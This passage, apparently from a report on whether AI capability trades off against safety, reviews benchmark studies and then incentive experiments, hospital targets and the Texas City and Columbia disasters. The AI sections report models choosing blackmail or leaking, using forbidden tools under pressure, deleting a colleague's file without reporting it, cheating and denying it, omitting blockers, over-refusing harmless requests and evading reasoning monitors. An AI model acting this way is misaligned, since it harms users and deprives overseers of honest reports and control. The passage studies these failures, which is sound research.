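Wang and colleagues also compared capability with misconduct. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, and misconduct by how often a model chose blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large chose one of these in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. When the researchers added 19 newer models, the correlation was −0.16 across all 40 and +0.07 among the 19 alone.

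The larger panel gives reason to doubt the original −0.44, but it does not show that the trade-off has weakened or disappeared in newer models. The 95% interval for the change between the two panels runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero.

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The relation between capability and resistance to them was if anything positive, at +0.08 in the original panel and +0.34 in the expanded one. Anyone who claims that capable models are less safe therefore has to specify the kind of harm.

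### Scores that reward weakness or suspicion

One of the audited tests, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" flags all of them, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 2(0.527)/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was 0.702, only slightly higher than the program's score.

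The apparent relation between safety and capability also depends on the choice of score. F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model cleared had a correlation of only +0.16. Researchers analysing the same answers could therefore report a strong relation if they used F1, or almost none if they looked only at false alarms.

AgentHarm, another of the four tests, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best score of the 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, but it also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. This kind of test can make more capable models look less safe simply because they complete more of the tasks they attempt.

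### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

The clearest trade-off in these comparisons is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions in total.

Item response theory comes from human testing. Instead of just counting correct answers, it estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

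1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If a model's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty, it succeeds 88% of the time when a is 2, but only 62% of the time when a is 0.5. "Ability" here can mean a tendency to refuse, since that is what some of the benchmarks reward.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the pattern. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so no single number can summarize a model's safety on these tests. The number of factors is less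 certain, because one standard method for choosing it indicated two rather than three.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the two refusal tests were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more of these harmless ones.

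A difference in caution could produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model judges how suspicious each request looks and refuses everything above a cutoff. With a high cutoff, it refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. With a lower cutoff, it refuses 95 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff therefore blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A model that is better at telling the requests apart could refuse 95 of the harmful ones and only 10 of the harmless ones. The correlation suggests that the cutoff differs a lot between released models. It doesn't rule out making models better at telling requests apart, as safety training did for two of the four models in *ReSI*.

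The results for the contextual-harm factor are also somewhat encouraging. Models that scored high on it also tended to refuse strictly (a correlation of 0.65), but the two benchmarks it is based on did not show the same trade-off with over-refusal. One of them, AdvBench, consists of openly harmful requests, which a model can presumably refuse without also refusing harmless ones.

Averaging scores from such tests can rank the wrong model higher. A model that refuses every request would score 100 on HarmBench, 100 on SORRY-Bench and 0 on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67. A more useful model that scored 65 on each would rank below it.

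Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured how much a model's score can change when it knows it is being tested. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Giving this instruction with every question raised estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units. For a question with a discrimination of 1 that a model would normally refuse half the time, an increase of that size raises the refusal rate to about 84%. A model that noticed the test on its own, without being told to be cautious, might change less, but a shift even half as large could move it well up a ranking.

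### Giving in under pressure

Most refusal tests use a single request. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents a legitimate task and two tools, one safe and one dangerous, that could supposedly complete it. The instructions prohibited the dangerous tool and explained what harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and increasingly urgent messages then pressed the agent to finish. An agent failed if it used the dangerous tool at any point.

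The 12 models failed in 46.9% of scenarios on average, from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failure rates had almost no correlation (about 0.10 in absolute value) with scores on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely separate from this kind of safety. Twelve models are too few to support such a firm conclusion. In a sample that small, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to +0.57. The evidence does count against a very strong relation in either direction.

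The models' safety ranking depended on how much pressure they were under. Before any pressure messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the third safest of the 12 models, with a failure rate of 3.7%. Under full pressure it was the second least safe, at 77.8%. Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate rose only from 3.6% to 12.2%. Giving the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name also raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about the tool's consequences stayed the same. Testing the models only without pressure, or only with tools whose names sounded dangerous, would have produced a different relation between capability and safety.

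### Cheating by current agents

More recent comparisons measure how often agents cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

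The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models available. So a model can be near the frontier of capability and rarely cheat in these scenarios. But the low rates may come from the effort those two companies put into preventing cheating, and an equally capable model made with less of that effort might cheat much more often. Rates can also differ greatly between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

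The UK AI Security Institute found less variation in its tests of hacking skills, where cheating meant breaking the rules of the exercise to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of their 475 runs each. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between capability and the tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect that training methods are responsible instead. Cheating could still become more dangerous at a constant rate, because a more capable model can find more effective ways to cheat.

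Asking models afterwards whether they tried to cheat doesn't solve the measurement problem. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

Cheating can also inflate the capability score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked each run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate to 26.1% (41.5% × (1 − 0.371)). Cheating raised individual models' results up to fivefold.

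Counting cheated passes as successes can create an apparent trade-off between capability and safety. Suppose two models can each solve 30% of the tasks honestly, and one also cheats its way through another 20%. A benchmark that counts only passes would score the cheating model at 50% and the honest one at 30%. Anyone comparing those scores with cheating rates would conclude that the more capable model is less safe, although the two are equally skilled. In Kouremetis's tests, strict instructions with explicit penalties reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, which would also have changed the capability ranking.

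### Successive versions from one developer

Comparing a developer's new model with its previous one controls for some of the differences between companies. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models advise people with few real options, such as a stateless person who might be detained for going to the police. An AI judge scored the advice from 1 to 5 on several measures, including whether the person could act on it and whether it was safe to follow.

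Advice from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was much more feasible than advice from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 2.92) but slightly less safe (2.86 against 2.95). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both feasibility (4.17 against 2.75) and safety (3.08 against 2.59). Most of that safety gain came from a lower risk of physical harm, while the risk of punishment by a family, employer or community fell much less.

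Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that stronger models are not consistently safer. Yet in their published scores, feasibility and safety have a rank correlation of about +0.87 across all 15 models. Among the eight models with the most feasible advice, the correlation is only about +0.16. The weakest models did badly on both measures, which accounts for most of the overall relation. A study that includes many weak models can therefore find that capability and safety rise together, even if the two are barely related among the models a customer would choose between.

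OpenAI's recent models have improved in some aspects of safety and controllability but worsened in others. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in material the agent reads. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests. But according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

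Its successor also improved in some ways and got worse in others. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), adds that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

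Some of these problems look avoidable without giving up the improvements. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Awareness of being tested is more troublesome because it makes the improved workplace results harder to trust.

### What one developer would lose

A developer deciding whether to make its model more capable needs to know how that would affect the model's safety. The correlation between capability and safety across released models can differ from that effect, even in sign.

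Suppose a well-funded developer has a model that scores 80 for both capability and safety, and raises capability to 90, which lowers safety to 70. A poorer developer's model starts at 50 for both and moves to 60 for capability and 40 for safety. Each developer gave up a point of safety for every point of capability, but the correlation across the four model versions is +0.8, because the richer developer's versions score higher on both. Conversely, if the most capable developers cared least about safety, the correlation could be negative even though each of them could improve both.

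After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' rankings on avoiding misconduct and more than half on resisting jailbreaks. Within each developer's models, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding misconduct and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These averages are rough because only six developers had the four or more models needed for this comparison.

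*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found no general relation between the size of the 32 open models it tested and how easily attacks succeeded. Within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, however, larger models were easier to attack, while larger Gemma models were safer. Some of these families contain only two or three models, and a larger model isn't always more capable. The paper draws no firm conclusion about model design from the safest models because developers' safety data, training methods and effort are not directly comparable.

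Models also share ancestors. Of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and DeepSeek built its distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on its own model's reasoning. Related models often have the same strengths and faults, so testing ten of them provides much less evidence than testing ten unrelated ones. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume independent observations, so the intervals they give for related models are too narrow.

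Finally, these comparisons include only released models. If a developer makes a model more capable, finds that it has become much less safe and decides not to release it, that model never enters the data. The released models could then show no trade-off because developers had withheld the worst examples of it.

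## Field experiments in schools, hospitals and factories

Comparing released models can't show how pressure to raise one measure affects the people who build them. Outside AI, economists have randomly assigned bonuses to teachers and factory workers, then checked whether the work that earned no bonus got worse. That work got worse in some Chinese factories, but two large school trials found no sign of this. Evidence from English hospitals, which doesn't come from randomized experiments, is mixed.

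### Two trials in schools

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in rural Kenya. A Dutch charity picked 50 of them at random and offered their teachers prizes if the school's pupils scored well or improved on the district exams. The prizes, such as a suit or a tea set, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary. The formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam, so that teachers had no reason to keep weak pupils away.

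By the second year, the programme schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on that formula. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam. A pupil who sat it scored 38 on average, while an absent pupil counted as about 13, so each extra candidate added about 25 points. Participation rose by 7 pupils in every 100, which raised the average across all pupils by about 1.8 points. Those who sat the exam also scored about 1.7 points higher, but they were 59% of all pupils, so this raised the average by 1.0 point.

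The rest looks like fairly narrow learning. Headmasters reported more test preparation sessions. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, although that comparison rests on only four of the harder multiple-choice questions. On separate exams that earned teachers nothing, the programme had almost no effect in the second year. Teachers didn't come to school more often than before or set more homework, and just as many pupils dropped out. A year after the prizes ended, the schools had lost their lead on the formula.

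*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a larger trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers earned a bonus for the whole school's improvement in maths and language. In another 100, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' improvement. The last 100 schools had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

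After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, subjects for which their teachers received no bonus. The gains were as large on questions that tested understanding in an unfamiliar way as on textbook exercises. When the individual bonuses continued for five years, pupils who had spent all of primary school under them were 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science.

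Neither trial found crowding out, meaning a loss in unrewarded learning, although people usually read the two as pointing in opposite directions. The Kenyan estimate for the unrewarded exams, after adjusting for earlier scores, was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.14 to +0.11, which doesn't rule out a modest loss. Given that interval, the difference between Kenya's result and India's gain in science could be due to chance, though the difference from India's gain in social studies probably isn't. The trials also tested different things. In the second year, Kenya's unrewarded exams covered English and maths in a new format, while India's covered other subjects.

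### Why the bonuses did so little harm

Teachers in both countries could have taught more than they did. In Kenya they were absent about 20% of the time. In India about 25% were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching when inspectors visited. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that in these conditions a bonus can improve learning even if it encourages the wrong kind of teaching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of good teaching produces one unit of learning and an hour of drill produces half a unit. Switching to 30 hours of drill lowers learning from 20 units to 15 if the teacher was doing 20 hours of good teaching, but raises it from 8 to 15 if the teacher was doing only 8.

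What the Indian teachers did differently is less clear, because they attended no more often and inspectors saw no difference in their lessons. In interviews, 16% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5% elsewhere. Teachers in the bonus schools also said they had set more homework. Such answers may be unreliable, since 75% of the teachers interviewed in the Kenyan trial said they had set more homework but their pupils' reports showed no increase. The extra classes are the more believable explanation in India, because pupils improved more if their teachers reported holding them, while reported homework made no clear difference.

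The Indian bonus was also hard to game. It rose in proportion to the average improvement of all pupils (above a small minimum in the first year), which left teachers little reason to focus on children just below a pass mark. Outside teams ran the tests, checked pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. They found two cases of cheating in the second year, and the schools or teachers involved lost their bonuses.

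Chicago's policy had higher stakes and a less careful design. The city held back pupils with low scores and put weak schools on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) compared the results with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities. Maths and reading scores rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a separate low-stakes state exam. Schools moved more pupils into special education and gave less attention to science and social studies, the same subjects that improved in India. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute many of these harms to the city's cut-off scores. Jacob couldn't assign the policy at random, so his evidence about causes is weaker than theirs, but it is the clearest evidence of crowding out in these school studies.

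Some Chicago teachers went further and helped their pupils cheat. Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for sudden jumps in scores and suspicious runs of identical answers. According to Glewwe and colleagues' summary of the results, 4% to 5% of the city's elementary school teachers cheated in this way, and cheating increased after the stakes went up. Glewwe and colleagues also describe a milder trick in Virginia, where school districts served higher-calorie lunches on exam days. Both practices make the score less informative, as in Goodhart's law. Unlike crowding out, they take little time away from other lessons and can leave everything else unchanged.

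### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for hospitals in England, published ratings of how well they did, and put managers of failing hospitals at risk of losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

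They also collected cases of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of their official arrival. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and an estimated 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result. This is a clear case of crowding out, because new and returning patients compete for the same appointments.

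Others looked for such harm nationwide and did not find it. Steven Kelman and John Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), examined the four-hour target between 2003 and 2006. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the neglect or manipulation that critics had predicted. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), compared England with Scotland, which has a similar health service but did not enforce targets in the same way. They found that the English targets shortened waits without diverting effort from less closely monitored care or worsening patients' health at discharge.

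Both sets of findings can be true. Bevan and Hood show that gaming happened, but their cases can't establish how common it was. National statistics can show whether the typical patient suffered, but 25 people losing their sight would hardly change an average over millions. Health spending was also rising quickly, so many hospitals could probably shorten their queues by hiring staff instead of taking them from other patients. A hospital on a fixed budget might have had to take more staff from other patients, as the eye hospital did.

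### Secret inspectors in Chinese factories

Trade-offs may be weak or missing because workers know their employer can see the work it doesn't reward. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, designed an experiment to remove this possibility. They studied 126 workers at five factories in south-east China that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packing. Managers recorded how much each person produced, but inspected at most 5% of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced it to its maker.

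Each worker spent about a day on normal pay, a day with a bonus for output above a demanding target, and a day with only a letter of encouragement. Half got the bonus before the letter, and the rest got it after. The letter alone raised output by 9% over normal. The bonus, worth about 40% of basic pay, raised it by a further 16%.

Quality fell at the same time. Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter, but that figure is doubtful. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one ten-millionth to every rate before taking logs, which makes the step from no defects to one enormous. They report that changing the added number does not change their results, but the raw averages are a safer guide. Workers made 0.9% of all possible mistakes on normal pay, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6%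 with the bonus. The increase from the letter to the bonus is a third. If the two had the same effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Whether the bonus was worth paying depends on the cost of a mistake. If a factory makes 1,000 items in a day with the letter, and each item offers one chance for a mistake, 12 would be faulty at the average rates. With the bonus, it would make about 1,160 items, of which 19 would be faulty. That is 160 more items and 7 more faulty ones. Ignoring the cost of the bonus itself, the factory comes out ahead unless a fault costs more than about 23 items are worth. The bonus is probably worth paying if the fault is a badly packed clock, but less likely to be if it is an alarm that fails in a fire.

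The trade-off appeared only in factories that normally paid by the hour. In those factories, the bonus raised output by 29% compared with the letter and, by the log estimate, nearly doubled the defect rate. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4% and defects did not clearly change. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. If so, the result does not show that paying for quantity is harmless, because their model implies that these workers had given up some quality before the experiment began and an extra bonus could reduce it little further. The factories also did different work, and the experiment did not randomize their type of basic pay.

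### Mistaking the measure for the goal

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) study what they call surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. This differs from neglecting quality to earn a bonus, which a worker may do while knowing that quality matters. For example, a manager who has to make customers happier may come to think of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself. If unhappy customers stop answering the survey, the score goes up and the manager believes satisfaction has improved.

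Choi and colleagues explain this with the psychological theory of attribute substitution. People faced with a hard question ("are our customers satisfied?") often answer an easier one ("what was the score?") without noticing. In two experiments, managers were most likely to make this mistake when their pay depended on a single measure of a goal, and less likely when it depended on several.

The study *Surrogation* found that giving managers a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even without a bonus. This limits what a flat salary, the remedy from the multitask model, can achieve, since managers who see the score every day may still mistake it for the goal. Letting them help choose the goal seems to help. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had selected the strategy themselves were less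 prone to surrogation.

These experiments show that people mistake a measure for the thing it is meant to measure, and what makes this more likely, but they don't show how much damage the mistake does in a working company. An AI company's safety team could easily make it too. For example, a team that reports the share of harmful requests its model refuses may come to think of that figure as safety itself.

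### When crowding out appeared

The field studies differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them can only suggest which conditions matter.

| Setting | Reward or threat | Unrewarded work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan schools | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's salary | Other exams, attendance, homework | No clear change |
| Indian schools | Bonuses averaging 3% of a year's salary | Science, social studies | Improved |
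| Chicago schools | Probation for schools, pupils held back | Science, social studies | Got less attention |
| English hospitals | Public ratings, managers' jobs | Follow-up appointments, other care | Serious harm at one hospital, none found on average |
| Chinese factories, hourly pay | Bonus of about 40% of basic pay | Quality | Got worse |
| Chinese factories, piece rates | Bonus of about 40% of basic pay | Quality | No clear change |

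Overlap between the tasks seems to matter most. In India, the gains in maths and language statistically accounted for nearly all the gains in science and social studies, presumably because a child who reads better can learn more from any textbook. In clock packing, by contrast, working faster does not make the work more careful.

It also matters whether anyone can see the unrewarded work. An earlier experiment in one of the same Chinese factories gave workers a bonus for quantity in jobs where managers could see the quality, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a study of academic referees who were paid to submit reports on time. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, stayed as good, but their anonymous comments to authors got slightly shorter. Visibility can't explain everything, though. In the first year of the Indian trial, schools heard about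 the science and social studies tests only a week beforehand, yet their pupils were already ahead in both subjects.

Crowding out does not require high stakes, since a one-day bonus was enough to cause it in the factories. High stakes may matter more for cheating, which increased in Chicago when the stakes rose. None of these studies randomly varied the size of the reward, so the separate effect of stakes remains uncertain.

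An audit can check either rewarded or unrewarded work. India's outside examiners protected the rewarded score from cheating, but they would not have caught a teacher who neglected art or music. The secret inspectors in China checked the unrewarded work, and if managers had done so openly, the workers would have had a reason to keep quality up. An employer worried that rewarded work will crowd out other work needs to audit the unrewarded work.

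### How far AI companies resemble these workplaces

The factory experiment most closely matches AI development where quality is hard to observe. Managers at an AI company can't easily tell a thorough safety test from an easy one, just as the factory managers couldn't tell a careless worker's output from a careful worker's. A company could use the researchers' method by planting known faults in a model and recording how many each safety team finds.

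Other conditions hold only in part. Some AI tasks complement each other, as language and science did in India, while others, such as tuning a model and testing it for misuse, need time from the same engineers. The stakes are high because benchmark results affect sales and investment. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute audit some models, but developers run many of the published tests themselves. AI engineers probably have less spare time than teachers who miss one day in four or five, so extra capability work is more likely to displace other work. But a company whose budget is growing fast can hire more people, as the hospitals could.

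The analogy is much weaker for a model in training than for the staff who train it. Kenyan teachers kept assigning homework at the same rate even though it earned them nothing, perhaps from habit or professional pride. Nothing similar restrains a model in training unless developers add it, for example by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. The school and factory results are therefore evidence about how companies divide their effort, but they provide little evidence about whether training a model to reason weakens its refusals.

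AI safety also depends on failures that are far rarer than badly packed clocks. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, and pressure for capability doubles the rate. A study would need about 235,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. The factory experiment had 2,272 hourly records in total. A developer can run a model on 235,000 tasks, but no company makes enough release decisions to study them this way.

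## Accident inquiries and company scandals

Disasters are too rare to study with experiments like the one in the Chinese factories, so most of the evidence about them comes from inquiries. Investigators can trace a single failure through years of budgets, bonuses and emails. At an oil refinery, a space agency and a bank, they found that managers had pushed hard to cut costs, meet deadlines or increase sales and missed the damage this did elsewhere.

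### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates flammable liquids. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spurted from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

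According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the whole plant was safe. Personal injuries mostly come from accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. Preventing leaks and explosions, known as process safety, depends on maintenance, alarms and training. A plant can therefore have few personal injuries while its pipes corrode.

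The injury rate was the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, and BP counted each death as one injury. If a hypothetical site with 2,000 workers had 20 injuries and no deaths one year, then 10 injuries and 3 deaths the next, its rate would fall from 1.0 to 0.65. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004, and in July of that year managers reported the site's "best ever" injury rate.

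The Texas City refinery had been cutting its budget for years. Capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. After BP and Amoco merged, BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly did. The head of another BP refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City's central training staff shrank from 28 to eight. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but managers chose a cheaper option. In late 2004, BP's executives asked for another 25% cut, and the head of Texas City got less than half of it reversed.

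Cost targets, not the injury rate, caused these cuts, but the good injury figures made the consequences easier to miss. BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City before the explosion but held back because injury rates had improved. The bonus scheme also favored cost over safety, with half of the bonus depending on costs and a tenth on safety. For 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the scheme's only safety measure.

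A change to the refinery's bonus formula provides the best evidence of effort substitution. In 2003 the formula stopped including the completion rate for process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended by an audit. That rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager linked the fall to the change. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 to 607 a year over the same period. Differences between companies can't explain these trends, because the figures all come from one site, but budget pressure and changes of management might.

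The US workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. Its only planned process-safety inspection of Texas City before the explosion was in 1998.

A BP spokesman disputed the role of the budget, saying in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* that the company's own investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor or immediate cause. That is compatible with much of the official account, since a budget cut is never an immediate cause in the way a broken alarm is. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, agreed that injury rates had given BP false confidence and added that other companies used them in the same way. But it did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from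 safety, and its terms of reference excluded the cause of the explosion.

An AI company could make the same mistake by judging safety from how often its model refuses plainly harmful requests. Such requests are common and easy to count, but the refusal rate is weak evidence of whether an agent will delete a customer's database. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted refineries to track whether staff inspected equipment on time and how often near misses occurred. For an AI company, the equivalents might be the share of known faults fixed before release and the number of times an agent got past a monitor.

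### Deadlines and budgets at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing about a minute after launch, and hot air entered through the damage during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

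NASA managers were pushing to meet a launch date. In 2001 the agency had promised Congress that it would launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* says the promise was meant to calm concerns about a project that was late and over budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial, and several NASA employees complained to the Board about the pressure to meet it.

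The shuttle programme had also lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, partly because NASA repeatedly used shuttle money to cover overspending on the Space Station. NASA cut the shuttle workforce and contracted out some of the work, including safety oversight. Congress and the White House bear some of the responsibility because they set NASA's budget. But NASA kept its ambitious plans when that budget stopped growing.

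NASA's safety staff were in a weak position to object. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a central safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at each space centre still reported to the centre's director. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found only the "vestiges" of a once robust safety system in the shuttle programme. A rule that safety staff must approve each launch, the kind of restriction Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind, helps only if those staff can refuse without being overruled.

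Foam strikes on earlier shuttle flights were the missed warning. When PBS asked why nobody had examined them in more depth, the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the programme had come to emphasise cost and schedule.

Earlier successes made the risk look smaller than it was. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without a loss, and in 2001 an official testified that the agency had reduced the risk by more than a factor of five. The safe flights couldn't confirm that, because 87 successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 1 in 30 per flight. That is only slightly better than the one loss in the shuttle's first 25 flights.

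### Rasmussen's model of drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a general explanation of how organisations get into this position. It describes their work as having three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation runs out of money; beyond the second, staff find the workload unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways of working to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures push the work towards the limit of safe operation. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last. Unless something counteracts this, the organisation drifts towards the limit without anybody deciding to take more risk.

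The drift is hard to see because dangerous workplaces usually have several layers of defence. Suppose a plant has four independent defences, each of which fails in one of every ten plant startups. An accident requires all four to fail, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 startups. If two of the defences have stopped working, the risk rises to 1 in 100. Even then, the next 20 startups have an 82% chance of passing without an accident, so staff may see nothing wrong.

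Similarly, in the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report it, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

In Rasmussen's main example, a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium after different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions to save time or money. Heavy loads and too many passengers made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a change of route affected how the crew worked in port. Each decision made sense to the people making it, but nobody could see their combined effect. Rasmussen infers that preventing the particular mistake that triggers such an accident often only postpones the accident, since another mistake will eventually trigger it.

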